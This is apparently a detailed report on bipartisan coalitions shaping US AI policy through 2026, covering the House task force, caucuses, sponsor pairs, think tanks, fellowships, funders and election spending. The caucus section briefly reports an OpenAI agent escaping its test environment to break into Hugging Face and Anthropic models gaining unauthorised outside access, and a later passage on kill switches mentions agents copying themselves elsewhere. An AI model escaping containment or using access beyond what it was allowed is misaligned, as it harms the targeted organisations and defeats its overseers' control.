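The House set up its own bipartisan task force on AI in February 2024. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed 12 members from each party, with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as chair and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. The task force published its report on December 17, 2024. In *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) count 66 key findings and 85 recommendations across 15 subjects, including farming, energy and health care.

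The national security chapter is mostly about military uses of AI. The members warned that China had overtaken the United States in AI patent applications and journal publications, and they recommended closer oversight by Congress and more AI training at the Pentagon. A separate chapter covers open models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters needed to run them. The members accepted that open release helps researchers as well as criminals and foreign rivals, and they recommended no restrictions for now. They set out the options for preemption, including a temporary ban on state action, and recommended a study. These cautious positions allowed 24 people with very different politics to sign the same document, but also meant that the report gave Congress little to enact on the most dangerous systems.

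The task force made one firmer commitment when all 24 members endorsed 14 specific bills. Some passed committee, but none reached the House floor in that Congress. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, said this was "for strange but real reasons", according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025). Members reintroduced all 14 bills, but by the end of May 2025 no committee had taken one up. Beyer highlighted the CREATE AI Act, which would make permanent the shared computing resource for researchers that NSCAI had proposed. The Senate group had also backed this modest measure in its roadmap, but it still had not received a House floor vote.

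The task force ended when it delivered its report. NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* reported that Ami Bera, a California Democrat on the task force, wanted it to continue. Members of both parties pressed Johnson to create a successor.

The leaders of both groups later disagreed about preemption, which neither group had settled. When House Republicans proposed in May 2025 to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, Rounds supported the idea and Heinrich opposed it, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). Heinrich said the argument for overriding the states would have been better if Congress had passed its own bipartisan AI legislation.

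Obernolte and Lieu split a year later over a draft AI law. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft in June 2026. It would override state laws on AI development for three years. Lieu was by then leading a Democratic commission on AI with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. The commission rejected the draft the same day, saying that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, preferred that a bill come from the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

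### Caucuses

A caucus can outlast a task force because it has no final report to deliver. Any member can join, and nobody has to agree to a common text. House rules give caucuses no budget or staff of their own, so the members' offices do the work.

The oldest Senate example is the AI Caucus, which Heinrich founded in 2019 with Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican whom Rounds later replaced as co-chair. The caucus claims on its *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* page that 15 of its bills have become law. It gives four examples, all of which Congress passed as part of larger acts, mostly the fiscal 2021 defence act. These measures coordinate federal research, set rules for the government's own use of AI, require reports on deepfakes and adopt NSCAI's advice on military training, but none restricts what a private company may build or release. It is unclear how much credit the caucus deserves, since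 its members could have sponsored the same bills without it.

In the House, the older Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus aims to inform policymakers and help spread the benefits of AI. Beyer and Obernolte are among its chairs. On November 19, 2026, Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It is the first caucus in Congress to focus on the safety and security risks of advanced systems. The three co-chairs were responding to incidents earlier that year. In July, an experimental OpenAI agent left its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests.

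*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists five aims for the new caucus. Its members want to write AI safety bills and endorse existing bipartisan ones, respond quickly to AI incidents, keep congressional offices informed, raise public awareness, and influence Congress's agenda. The last aim includes giving a role to members who do not sit on the committees responsible for AI.

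After a serious incident, the caucus would bring together AI developers, technical specialists and government officials to brief members and staff and suggest responses. Between incidents, it would put individual offices in touch with specialists, which could help members who have no technical staff. An informal briefing is quicker to arrange than a committee hearing, but a caucus cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. After an incident like the Hugging Face breach, the company whose model was at fault would hold most of the evidence and could choose how much to share.

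Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, called that number notable because the White House has steadfastly opposed regulating AI. Including the co-chairs, eight of 29 are Republicans, three of them from Utah. The members disagree about what to pass. Obernolte and Trahan joined, as did Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer, whose commission had rejected Obernolte and Trahan's draft five months earlier. If the caucus tries to endorse a comprehensive bill, it will have to deal with that dispute.

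In September 2026 Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, announced an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses. It also wants a federal framework. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a standing group of House centrists from both parties, wrote to President Trump during his meeting with Xi Jinping that month. Its co-chairs and its AI working group asked for closer coordination with China on testing and incident reporting, along with clear consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. Such a letter needs no committee's approval, and a caucus can agree on one without choosing between rival bills.

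### Pairs of sponsors

Two legislators can agree on stricter measures than a large group can. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have worked together on AI since 2023, when they led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. That September, they published a framework for an AI law. It called for an independent body to license companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models, and for people to be able to sue when AI harms them. They also sponsored a narrower bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity websites have for what their users post. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in December 2023, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it by objecting.

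Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act followed in September 2025. It would create a testing programme rather than a new licensing body, and house it in the Energy Department, which already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to take part before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress. The bill would create less new bureaucracy than the framework, but it keeps the framework's most important security requirement, that companies go through the government before releasing a model.

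In a September 2026 letter, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that recent attacks by AI agents had removed "lingering doubts" about the danger and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly that AI could threaten human survival. But Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The bill had not become law by early December.

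Blumenthal gets a Republican who can argue for regulation inside the president's party. Hawley, who has long attacked the large technology companies, gets Democratic votes for a position that many of his Republican colleagues reject. The partnership also means that one of them is in the majority whichever party controls the Senate. Blumenthal was in the majority when they published the framework, Hawley was when they introduced the bill, and Blumenthal will be again in January 2027. This has kept the project alive through a change of president, although it has not been enough to win a vote.

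Lieu and Moran's narrower bill would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can use to shut a system down. The idea is easy to explain to voters and does not depend on a new agency. The switch would be most useful against an agent running on its developer's own computers. It would probably do little against a stolen model, because the thief could remove the switch, or against an agent that had copied itself elsewhere.

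Lieu needed a Republican partner for the bill to have any chance in a Republican House. An earlier one, Ken Buck, who co-sponsored his 2023 bill for an AI commission, resigned from Congress in March 2024. Moran gets a prominent role on an issue that worries voters. From January he will also have an ally among the leaders of the new majority, because Lieu is vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, which is made up of all House Democrats.

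The number of bills with sponsors from both parties makes the coalition look larger than it is, because the same few House Republicans keep sponsoring them. Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill to monitor how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. Harrigan is also a founding member of the new caucus, and he co-sponsored the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, as did Moran, Obernolte and Lieu. Still, that act has unusually broad support from organisations. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides names Google, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and the America First Policy Institute, a research group close to Trump. Lieu and Obernolte also both support the act, though they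 disagree about preemption.

In a letter of October 13, 2026, Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration, rather than Congress, to build a national response to AI risks around standards, testing, auditing and defensive AI. They wrote to Jay Clayton, who heads both the intelligence agencies and a new White House task force on AI, and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*, their main requests included a sufficient budget and enough technical staff for CAISI, which the letter calls by a newer name. They also wanted the government to be able to test advanced models independently, with additional capacity from qualified private testers.

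A second letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on November 17, gives more detail on cyberattacks. The senators asked for a "grand challenge" to shorten the time between the discovery of a serious software flaw and effective protection against it. The idea came partly from a proposal by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group. The senators asked Clayton's task force for a plan that assigns responsibilities to agencies and sets measurable milestones.

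Cantwell and Rounds hold complementary committee posts. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, which oversees CAISI, and is in line to chair it in January. Rounds chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. His signature made the letters harder for a Republican administration to dismiss as criticism from the opposition, and working with Cantwell gave him a partner on the committee responsible for civilian AI standards. The two took different sides on preemption in 2025, when Rounds favoured a moratorium on state AI laws and Cantwell led the effort to remove it, but the requests in their letters can be met without settling that dispute. However, the administration can ignore a letter. If Clayton and Kratsios do nothing, the senators will need money from the Appropriations Committees or a new law.

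### Proposals for a committee with real powers

Some members want a bipartisan body that can do more than advise. Lieu has privately asked Democratic leaders to create a select committee on AI in the new House, Solender reported. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, proposes a joint committee of both chambers, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. It had nine members from each chamber, with no more than five of each nine from one party. Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills directly to the House and Senate.

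A committee like that would remove one of the obstacles that stopped the task force's 14 bills, because its members would control the first stage. But the existing committees would have to give up some jurisdiction, and their chairs have strong reasons to resist. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, doubts that any arrangement in Congress will work. He argues that technology executives finance politicians and then help write the laws that govern their companies. His objection applies to a powerful committee at least as much as to a caucus, since companies would gain more from influencing the committee.

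### State legislators

Outside Congress, a multistate working group brings together Democratic and Republican state legislators who write AI bills. Its members include Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican representative in Texas, and three Democrats: Senator Katie Fry Hester of Maryland, Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado of Virginia and Representative Monique Priestley of Vermont. The group has no authority of its own, but its members can take what they learn from one another back to their legislatures, which pass laws far more readily than Congress does. Capriglione was the main author of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act did not come from the group, but it gave the group a Republican member who had passed an AI law.

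Republicans from Texas, Kentucky, Alaska and Montana signed an open letter from the group in December 2024. When the House proposed its ten-year moratorium the following May, Hester asked those Republicans to sign a second letter, this one against the moratorium. The members needed to agree only that states should remain free to write AI laws, whatever those laws contained. Priestley later said the moratorium had brought state legislators from the two parties closer together, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*.

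Capriglione also took his objections directly to John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, and to Cruz's staff. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. The margin was too wide to tell how much difference the state legislators made. The group planned to meet the next day to discuss its future, including whether to adopt a formal structure.

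## Expert organisations, their staff and their funders

A member of the House may employ up to 18 permanent staff, few of whom have built or studied an AI system. One aide often covers technology along with half a dozen other subjects. Congress had its own advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Research institutes, advocacy groups and fellowship programmes now supply much of the missing expertise, and private donors pay for a large part of it.

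### How expertise reaches a legislator

Published reports are the most visible way expert organisations influence policy, and they can give officials a shared vocabulary. In 2024, researchers at RAND listed 38 ways to steal an AI model and defined five levels of security against theft. A committee aide who wants to write a security requirement can start from those levels instead of inventing a standard.

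Private briefings are faster and leave no public record. Organisations time them to the legislative calendar, above all the annual defence bill. In 2025 the House and Senate versions of that bill contained more than 30 AI provisions between them, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Beyond Export Controls*. The group responded by starting a defence and intelligence programme on competition with China, autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's shortage of AI staff. It planned to work directly with officials and legislators on the questions they faced.

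Committee leaders choose the witnesses, and testimony is public, so an invitation shows which experts each party is willing to associate with publicly. In June 2025 the House committee on competition with China heard Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, alongside Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. House rules require witnesses from outside government to disclose relevant federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not private donations, which matter more in this field.

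Like NSCAI, these organisations write suggested bill text. This gives outsiders influence over details such as definitions and thresholds, which few members will read closely.

The last route is people who move between expert organisations and government. Jason Matheny ran the intelligence agencies' research arm, founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), served on NSCAI and worked in Biden's White House before becoming president of RAND in 2022. Ben Buchanan moved from CSET to the same White House, where he helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Someone who has worked in both knows which official will make a decision and what that official needs to see first. These moves can also make agreement within a small group of people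 who know one another look like a broad consensus.

### Research institutes and advocacy groups

| Organisation | Leading figure | Political position | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Jason Matheny, formerly of NSCAI and Biden's White House | Nonpartisan, with government contracts under both parties | Long technical studies, some of them classified |
| Center for a New American Security | Richard Fontaine, former adviser to the Republican senator John McCain | Centrist; two Democrats founded it | Policy reports and briefings |
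| Foundation for American Innovation | Zach Graves, a technology policy specialist | Right of centre | Short papers and commentary aimed at Republicans |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Brad Carson, former Democratic representative from Oklahoma | Bipartisan advocacy | Lobbying and campaigns for specific bills |
| AI Policy Network | Mark Beall, former head of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon | Bipartisan advocacy, with an emphasis on national security | Direct lobbying of Congress |
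| Alliance for Secure AI | Brendan Steinhauser, Republican campaign strategist | Bipartisan advocacy under conservative leadership | Advertising and work with journalists |

RAND has the closest ties to government, which pays for most of its research. Matheny told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The executive action was presumably Biden's main order on AI, which he signed that month. Trump later revoked it, so RAND's access to Biden's administration did little to protect that part of its work.

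The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) has long prepared people for government posts. Its founders, Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, both left for Obama's administration, and Robert Work ran the centre before he became deputy secretary of defense and then vice chair of NSCAI. CNAS names its donors, who include foundations, arms manufacturers, technology companies and foreign governments, so readers of its work on military AI can check whether a donor would profit from the advice.

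The Foundation for American Innovation can reach Republicans who would distrust an organisation with many Democratic alumni. Dean Ball joined the foundation in August 2025 after helping to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Its scholars generally oppose broad AI regulation, although several take catastrophic risks and Chinese competition seriously. They can help a bipartisan coalition by telling a conservative office which safety measures fit its principles.

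The three advocacy groups ask members of Congress for particular votes. Carson also held senior posts in Obama's Pentagon, and Steinhauser managed Senator John Cornyn's 2014 re-election campaign, so both had personal contacts in Congress before they worked on AI. Beall argues for AI security mainly on national security grounds, which helps him persuade members who dislike regulation but worry about China.

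The funders of these groups are often hard to identify because American non-profits do not have to name their donors to the public. Private foundations must list their grants in their tax filings, so researchers can trace money from a foundation to the groups it funds. Even so, an organisation with one large donor may look the same from outside as one with hundreds of small donors.

### An example of authorship across party lines

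Some reports owe part of their authority to their combination of authors. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, published by Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has four authors. Philip Zelikow worked in both Bush administrations and directed the 9/11 Commission. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar served under Clinton and Obama and is president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The other two are Matheny and Eric Schmidt.

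They argue that the United States and its partners must prepare for malicious groups or states to use AI as a weapon. Their summary, as published by the Hoover Institution, starts with a national security agenda for AI. They want governments to be able to assess the dangers of models independently, at a minimum before developers release powerful open models. They also propose a very large partnership with industry and three circles of international cooperation: countries taking part in the common defence, countries producing AI, and the wider group concerned about its risks.

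The four authors had an easier task than Congress because government can build the capacity to evaluate a model without having the authority to stop its release, and the parties disagree far more about the authority. Schmidt and Matheny had also served together on NSCAI, so the four did not start from entirely separate positions. But the report gave legislators in both parties a respectable source for the claim that government needs its own testers, which Cantwell and Rounds were still making in their letters in October 2026.

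### Fellowships

Fellowship programmes put specialists inside the offices that make policy. The best known in AI security is run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which grew out of a programme for 15 fellows working on AI or biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, explained its origin in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). While hiring for CSET, he met people who understood the technology but had never worked in policy. But employers, he said, thought it safer to hire policy staff and teach them some AI.

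Horizon gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training in how government works. They then talk to possible hosts, and either side can decline. If both agree, the fellow joins the host full time for one or two years at Horizon's expense. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. Zwetsloot said he kept pay near government levels so that fellows would be willing to stay afterwards.

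More than 90 per cent of Horizon's alumni have moved into full-time policy or government work, according to the programme's advertisement in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026). The fellowship's hosts have included the Senate Commerce Committee, the House committee on China and the Foundation for American Innovation. The Washington Examiner counted nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices among the hosts.

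TechCongress, an older programme, places technologists only in Congress. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports 130 placements and 35 fellows who later became congressional staff, or about 27 per cent. Horizon's figure also counts jobs in think tanks and federal agencies, so the two are not comparable. Of the five TechCongress fellows who took staff jobs in 2025, two went to Republican members, one to a Democrat and two to committees. The fellow who joined the Democrat, Representative Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, handles labour, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection and telecommunications as well as emerging technology.

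The Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by veterans of the atomic bomb project, places many of its fellows in executive agencies and publishes short policy proposals that officials can use quickly. Its *2025 Annual Report* calls this approach "policy entrepreneurship" and includes the effects of AI on biological and nuclear risks in the year's work.

These numbers are small compared with the thousands of staff in Congress. A fellow's importance depends on the office, and one specialist working for a committee chair may matter more than ten elsewhere. Zwetsloot himself called fellowships a poor long-term substitute for permanent experts in government.

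### From an open letter to a Senate bill

Proposals on AI security can also start with company employees, who see dangerous behaviour before outsiders do. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

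The signatories wanted the law changed because ordinary whistleblower protection covers people who report illegal acts. An engineer who believes a model could help someone make a pathogen may be reporting a danger that no law forbids. The company may also sue an engineer who breaks a confidentiality agreement, or withhold their shares.

Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill lists three Republican sponsors (Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley) and three Democratic sponsors (Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz). MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu planned to lead a matching bill in the House.

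The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) would ban retaliation against employees who report security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI technology. It would also protect those who report violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. The security provision appeals to senators worried about Chinese spies, and the other provision appeals to those worried about reckless companies. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, presents the bill as a response to severance and confidentiality agreements that discourage people from going to the government.

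The Senate referred Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, which gave him no control over the other committee's agenda. In June 2025, 22 organisations wrote to the health committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to Grassley's office (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). A year later, LegisLetter still showed no action since the day of the referral. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August, listed only one enacted AI law, a ban on publishing intimate images without consent. Grassley's bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

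The delay is striking because the bill avoids the two issues that have divided supporters of other AI bills, licensing models and overriding state law. It had a powerful Republican sponsor, an even party balance and outside support, but the committee responsible for it did not treat it as urgent. Even its supporters have given other measures priority. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute left whistleblower protection out of their minimum demands in a September letter to Senate leaders, listing it instead among other measures that deserved attention.

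OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company denied any connection, and she disputes the reason it gave. Sayidali and colleagues point out that employees in her position can rarely prove retaliation, so their coworkers may decide to keep quiet. A federal law would give employees somewhere to take a complaint, but it would still be hard to prove why an employer acted.

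### Philanthropic money

Open Philanthropy distributes money mainly for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Moskovitz has publicly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. Open Philanthropy was the main early funder of CSET and gave Horizon its first $2.9 million. In 2023 it gave RAND about $15 million, mostly for work on AI and biosecurity.

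The Future of Life Institute is funded differently and has a more confrontational style. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it digital tokens with a market value of about $665 million. The institute campaigns openly for binding limits on advanced AI, while Open Philanthropy has spent more on research and on training people. An office that hears from organisations funded by each is at least hearing from groups whose donors have separate fortunes, although both donors worry about the same kind of catastrophe.

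Tax filings only partly show who funds Horizon. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million (39 per cent). Another 59 per cent came through charities that manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to the charity and later recommends where it should go. The filings name the charity but not the donor. Open Philanthropy has used such a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which gave Horizon $6.5 million in 2022. If that money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, their share rises to about 61 per cent.

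### The dispute over Horizon fellows

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and influential think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings in Fortune. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators working on AI with Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow in his office. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was then proposing to license AI companies. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

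Critics feared the fellows would turn Congress's attention to distant catastrophes and away from rules on harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also saw a commercial motive, because Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and had ties to Anthropic, and licensing could protect such companies from smaller competitors. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that it was a "conflict of interest" for the AI industry to put staff where they might write laws about AI.

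Zwetsloot replied that Open Philanthropy had let him run the programme independently and that Horizon took no policy positions. Hosts and fellows decided together on the fellows' work. He said Horizon refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes, and that some former employees of AI companies were among those companies' sharper critics. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum". Its early supporters did include the Lonsdale family's fund. The investor Joe Lonsdale later backed Leading the Future, the industry's main campaign against strict AI regulation.

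The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay people who work in federal offices. Horizon's promise not to instruct fellows is also plausible, since an office can send home a fellow who pursues someone else's agenda. But a funder can influence the advice an office receives without instructing anyone. If it pays mainly for people who know about AI and biosecurity, many of them will already think the risks in those fields are important, and they will answer a senator's questions accordingly.

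There is little evidence that this changed what the senators did. The roadmap from Schumer's working group contained no binding rules for frontier models, which a successful campaign by people worried about catastrophe would have produced. Blumenthal's licensing proposal fits the accusation better, but he wrote it with Josh Hawley, who had his own long-standing quarrel with technology companies.

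The Washington Examiner raised a later case involving Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. It would help settle such cases if every office published each outside fellow's name, employer, funder and subjects covered. Critics could then compare placements with bills instead of inferring influence from a fellow's presence.

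### Company money and the 2026 elections

Philanthropists mainly funded research and staff, but in 2026 AI companies and their executives also tried to influence congressional elections through super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces the group's methods and some of its staff to the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 election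 campaign and to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm.

Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First in response. Both are former members of Congress. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million, and the company gave at least $20 million to an associated non-profit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its money on elections. The condition limits what Anthropic pays for directly, but its money can still free other donations for campaigns by covering policy advertising or staff.

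Both networks have one arm for each party, so their donors can support Democrats and Republicans without asking either to endorse the other. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million in spending by all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, with $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans. The party totals are almost equal without the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where the two networks spent about $23 million for and against the same candidate.

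The candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI. Together, the two networks spent more than 40 per cent of their primary money on him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have punished Bores for the RAISE Act, but it did not get a congressman who opposed such laws.

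| Contest | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in her primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
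| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, a Republican, in his primary | Ricketts won the general election |

The South Carolina figure comes from Stan. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives nearly $4.1 million for the same race and is the source for most of the other amounts outside New York. On this short list, Public First got the result it wanted in two of four contests and Leading the Future in one of three. These are too few contests to show which network spent better, and Democrats were winning widely that night for reasons that had little to do with either network. Public First in Alabama and Leading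 the Future in South Carolina both backed Republicans who lost.

Overall success rates are even less informative, because super PACs can give small sums to candidates who are sure to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods Leading the Future adopted. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Sledge found in late October that just 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general elections. Some of the money was hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings, says the Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules.

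A super PAC may gain more from a reputation for punishing opponents than from winning any single seat, since a legislator who fears millions of dollars in hostile advertising may never introduce a bill it opposes. The 2026 election results weakened that threat. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million.

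President Trump's allies meanwhile resented that its money was going to both parties rather than only to his agenda, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. A separate group, the Innovation Council, set out to support candidates who stand with the president and hold accountable those who don't. Donors who give to both parties to advance one policy risk each party treating gifts to the other as disloyalty.

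### Do shared funders make agreement less independent?

When several organisations give a legislator the same advice, their agreement is strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Suppose six groups each estimate how dangerous a model is, and the correlation between any two groups' errors is *r*. Their estimates then carry as much information as 6 / (1 + 5*r*) independent ones, which is four if *r* is 0.1 and fewer than two if *r* is 0.5. Nobody has measured *r* for AI policy organisations, but a common funder is one reason to expect it to be well above zero.

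The links among organisations funded by Open Philanthropy give grounds for this concern. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of CSET, which Matheny founded. Horizon's co-founder and one of its senior directors had worked at CSET. Matheny sat for a time on Horizon's advisory board, and RAND, which he now runs, has hosted Horizon fellows. A Senate office could read a CSET paper, hear a RAND briefing and ask its own Horizon fellow for a second opinion, and all three would come from organisations funded by the same donor.

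However, shared funding does not prove that the donor changed anyone's mind. Matheny was working on threats to human survival long before he ran an organisation that Open Philanthropy supported. Donors look for people who already agree with them, so the same pattern of grants would appear even if no recipient changed their views. This selection can still distort what Congress hears, because experts who share a donor's concerns get salaries, assistants and time to visit congressional offices, while equally capable people with other concerns may not.

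Company donations raise a more direct problem because the donor sells the product that Congress may regulate. Anthropic can sincerely believe that frontier models need stronger safeguards and also expect to meet the requirements more cheaply than a smaller rival. Leading the Future's donors have at least as much to gain from weak rules. Carson's two roles also complicate lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation. When the group asks a member of Congress for a vote, the member may remember that Carson, its president, also helped found a network that spends millions on elections, even if nobody mentions it.

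Agreement among groups is more convincing when their funders usually want different things. For example, no single donor's interest explains the range of groups behind the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. But when the Democratic and Republican arms of the same super PAC network support candidates with similar views on AI, the agreement may reflect only their shared funding.

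## Joint letters and surveys of former officials

A joint letter lets people from different parties and organisations take one public position without working together on anything else. Former officials often use joint letters because they no longer have votes or budgets but still have their titles. Confidential surveys collect the views of similar people. Legislators can take either as a sign that concern about AI crosses party lines, but the result depends heavily on whom the organiser invited.

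### How a joint letter is made

The organiser, usually an advocacy group, decides what to ask for and writes the text. A short text is easier to sign because it gives people less to object to. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority and names no policy. A letter to a committee that is about to amend a bill has to be more specific, and each added demand may lose the organiser some signatories.

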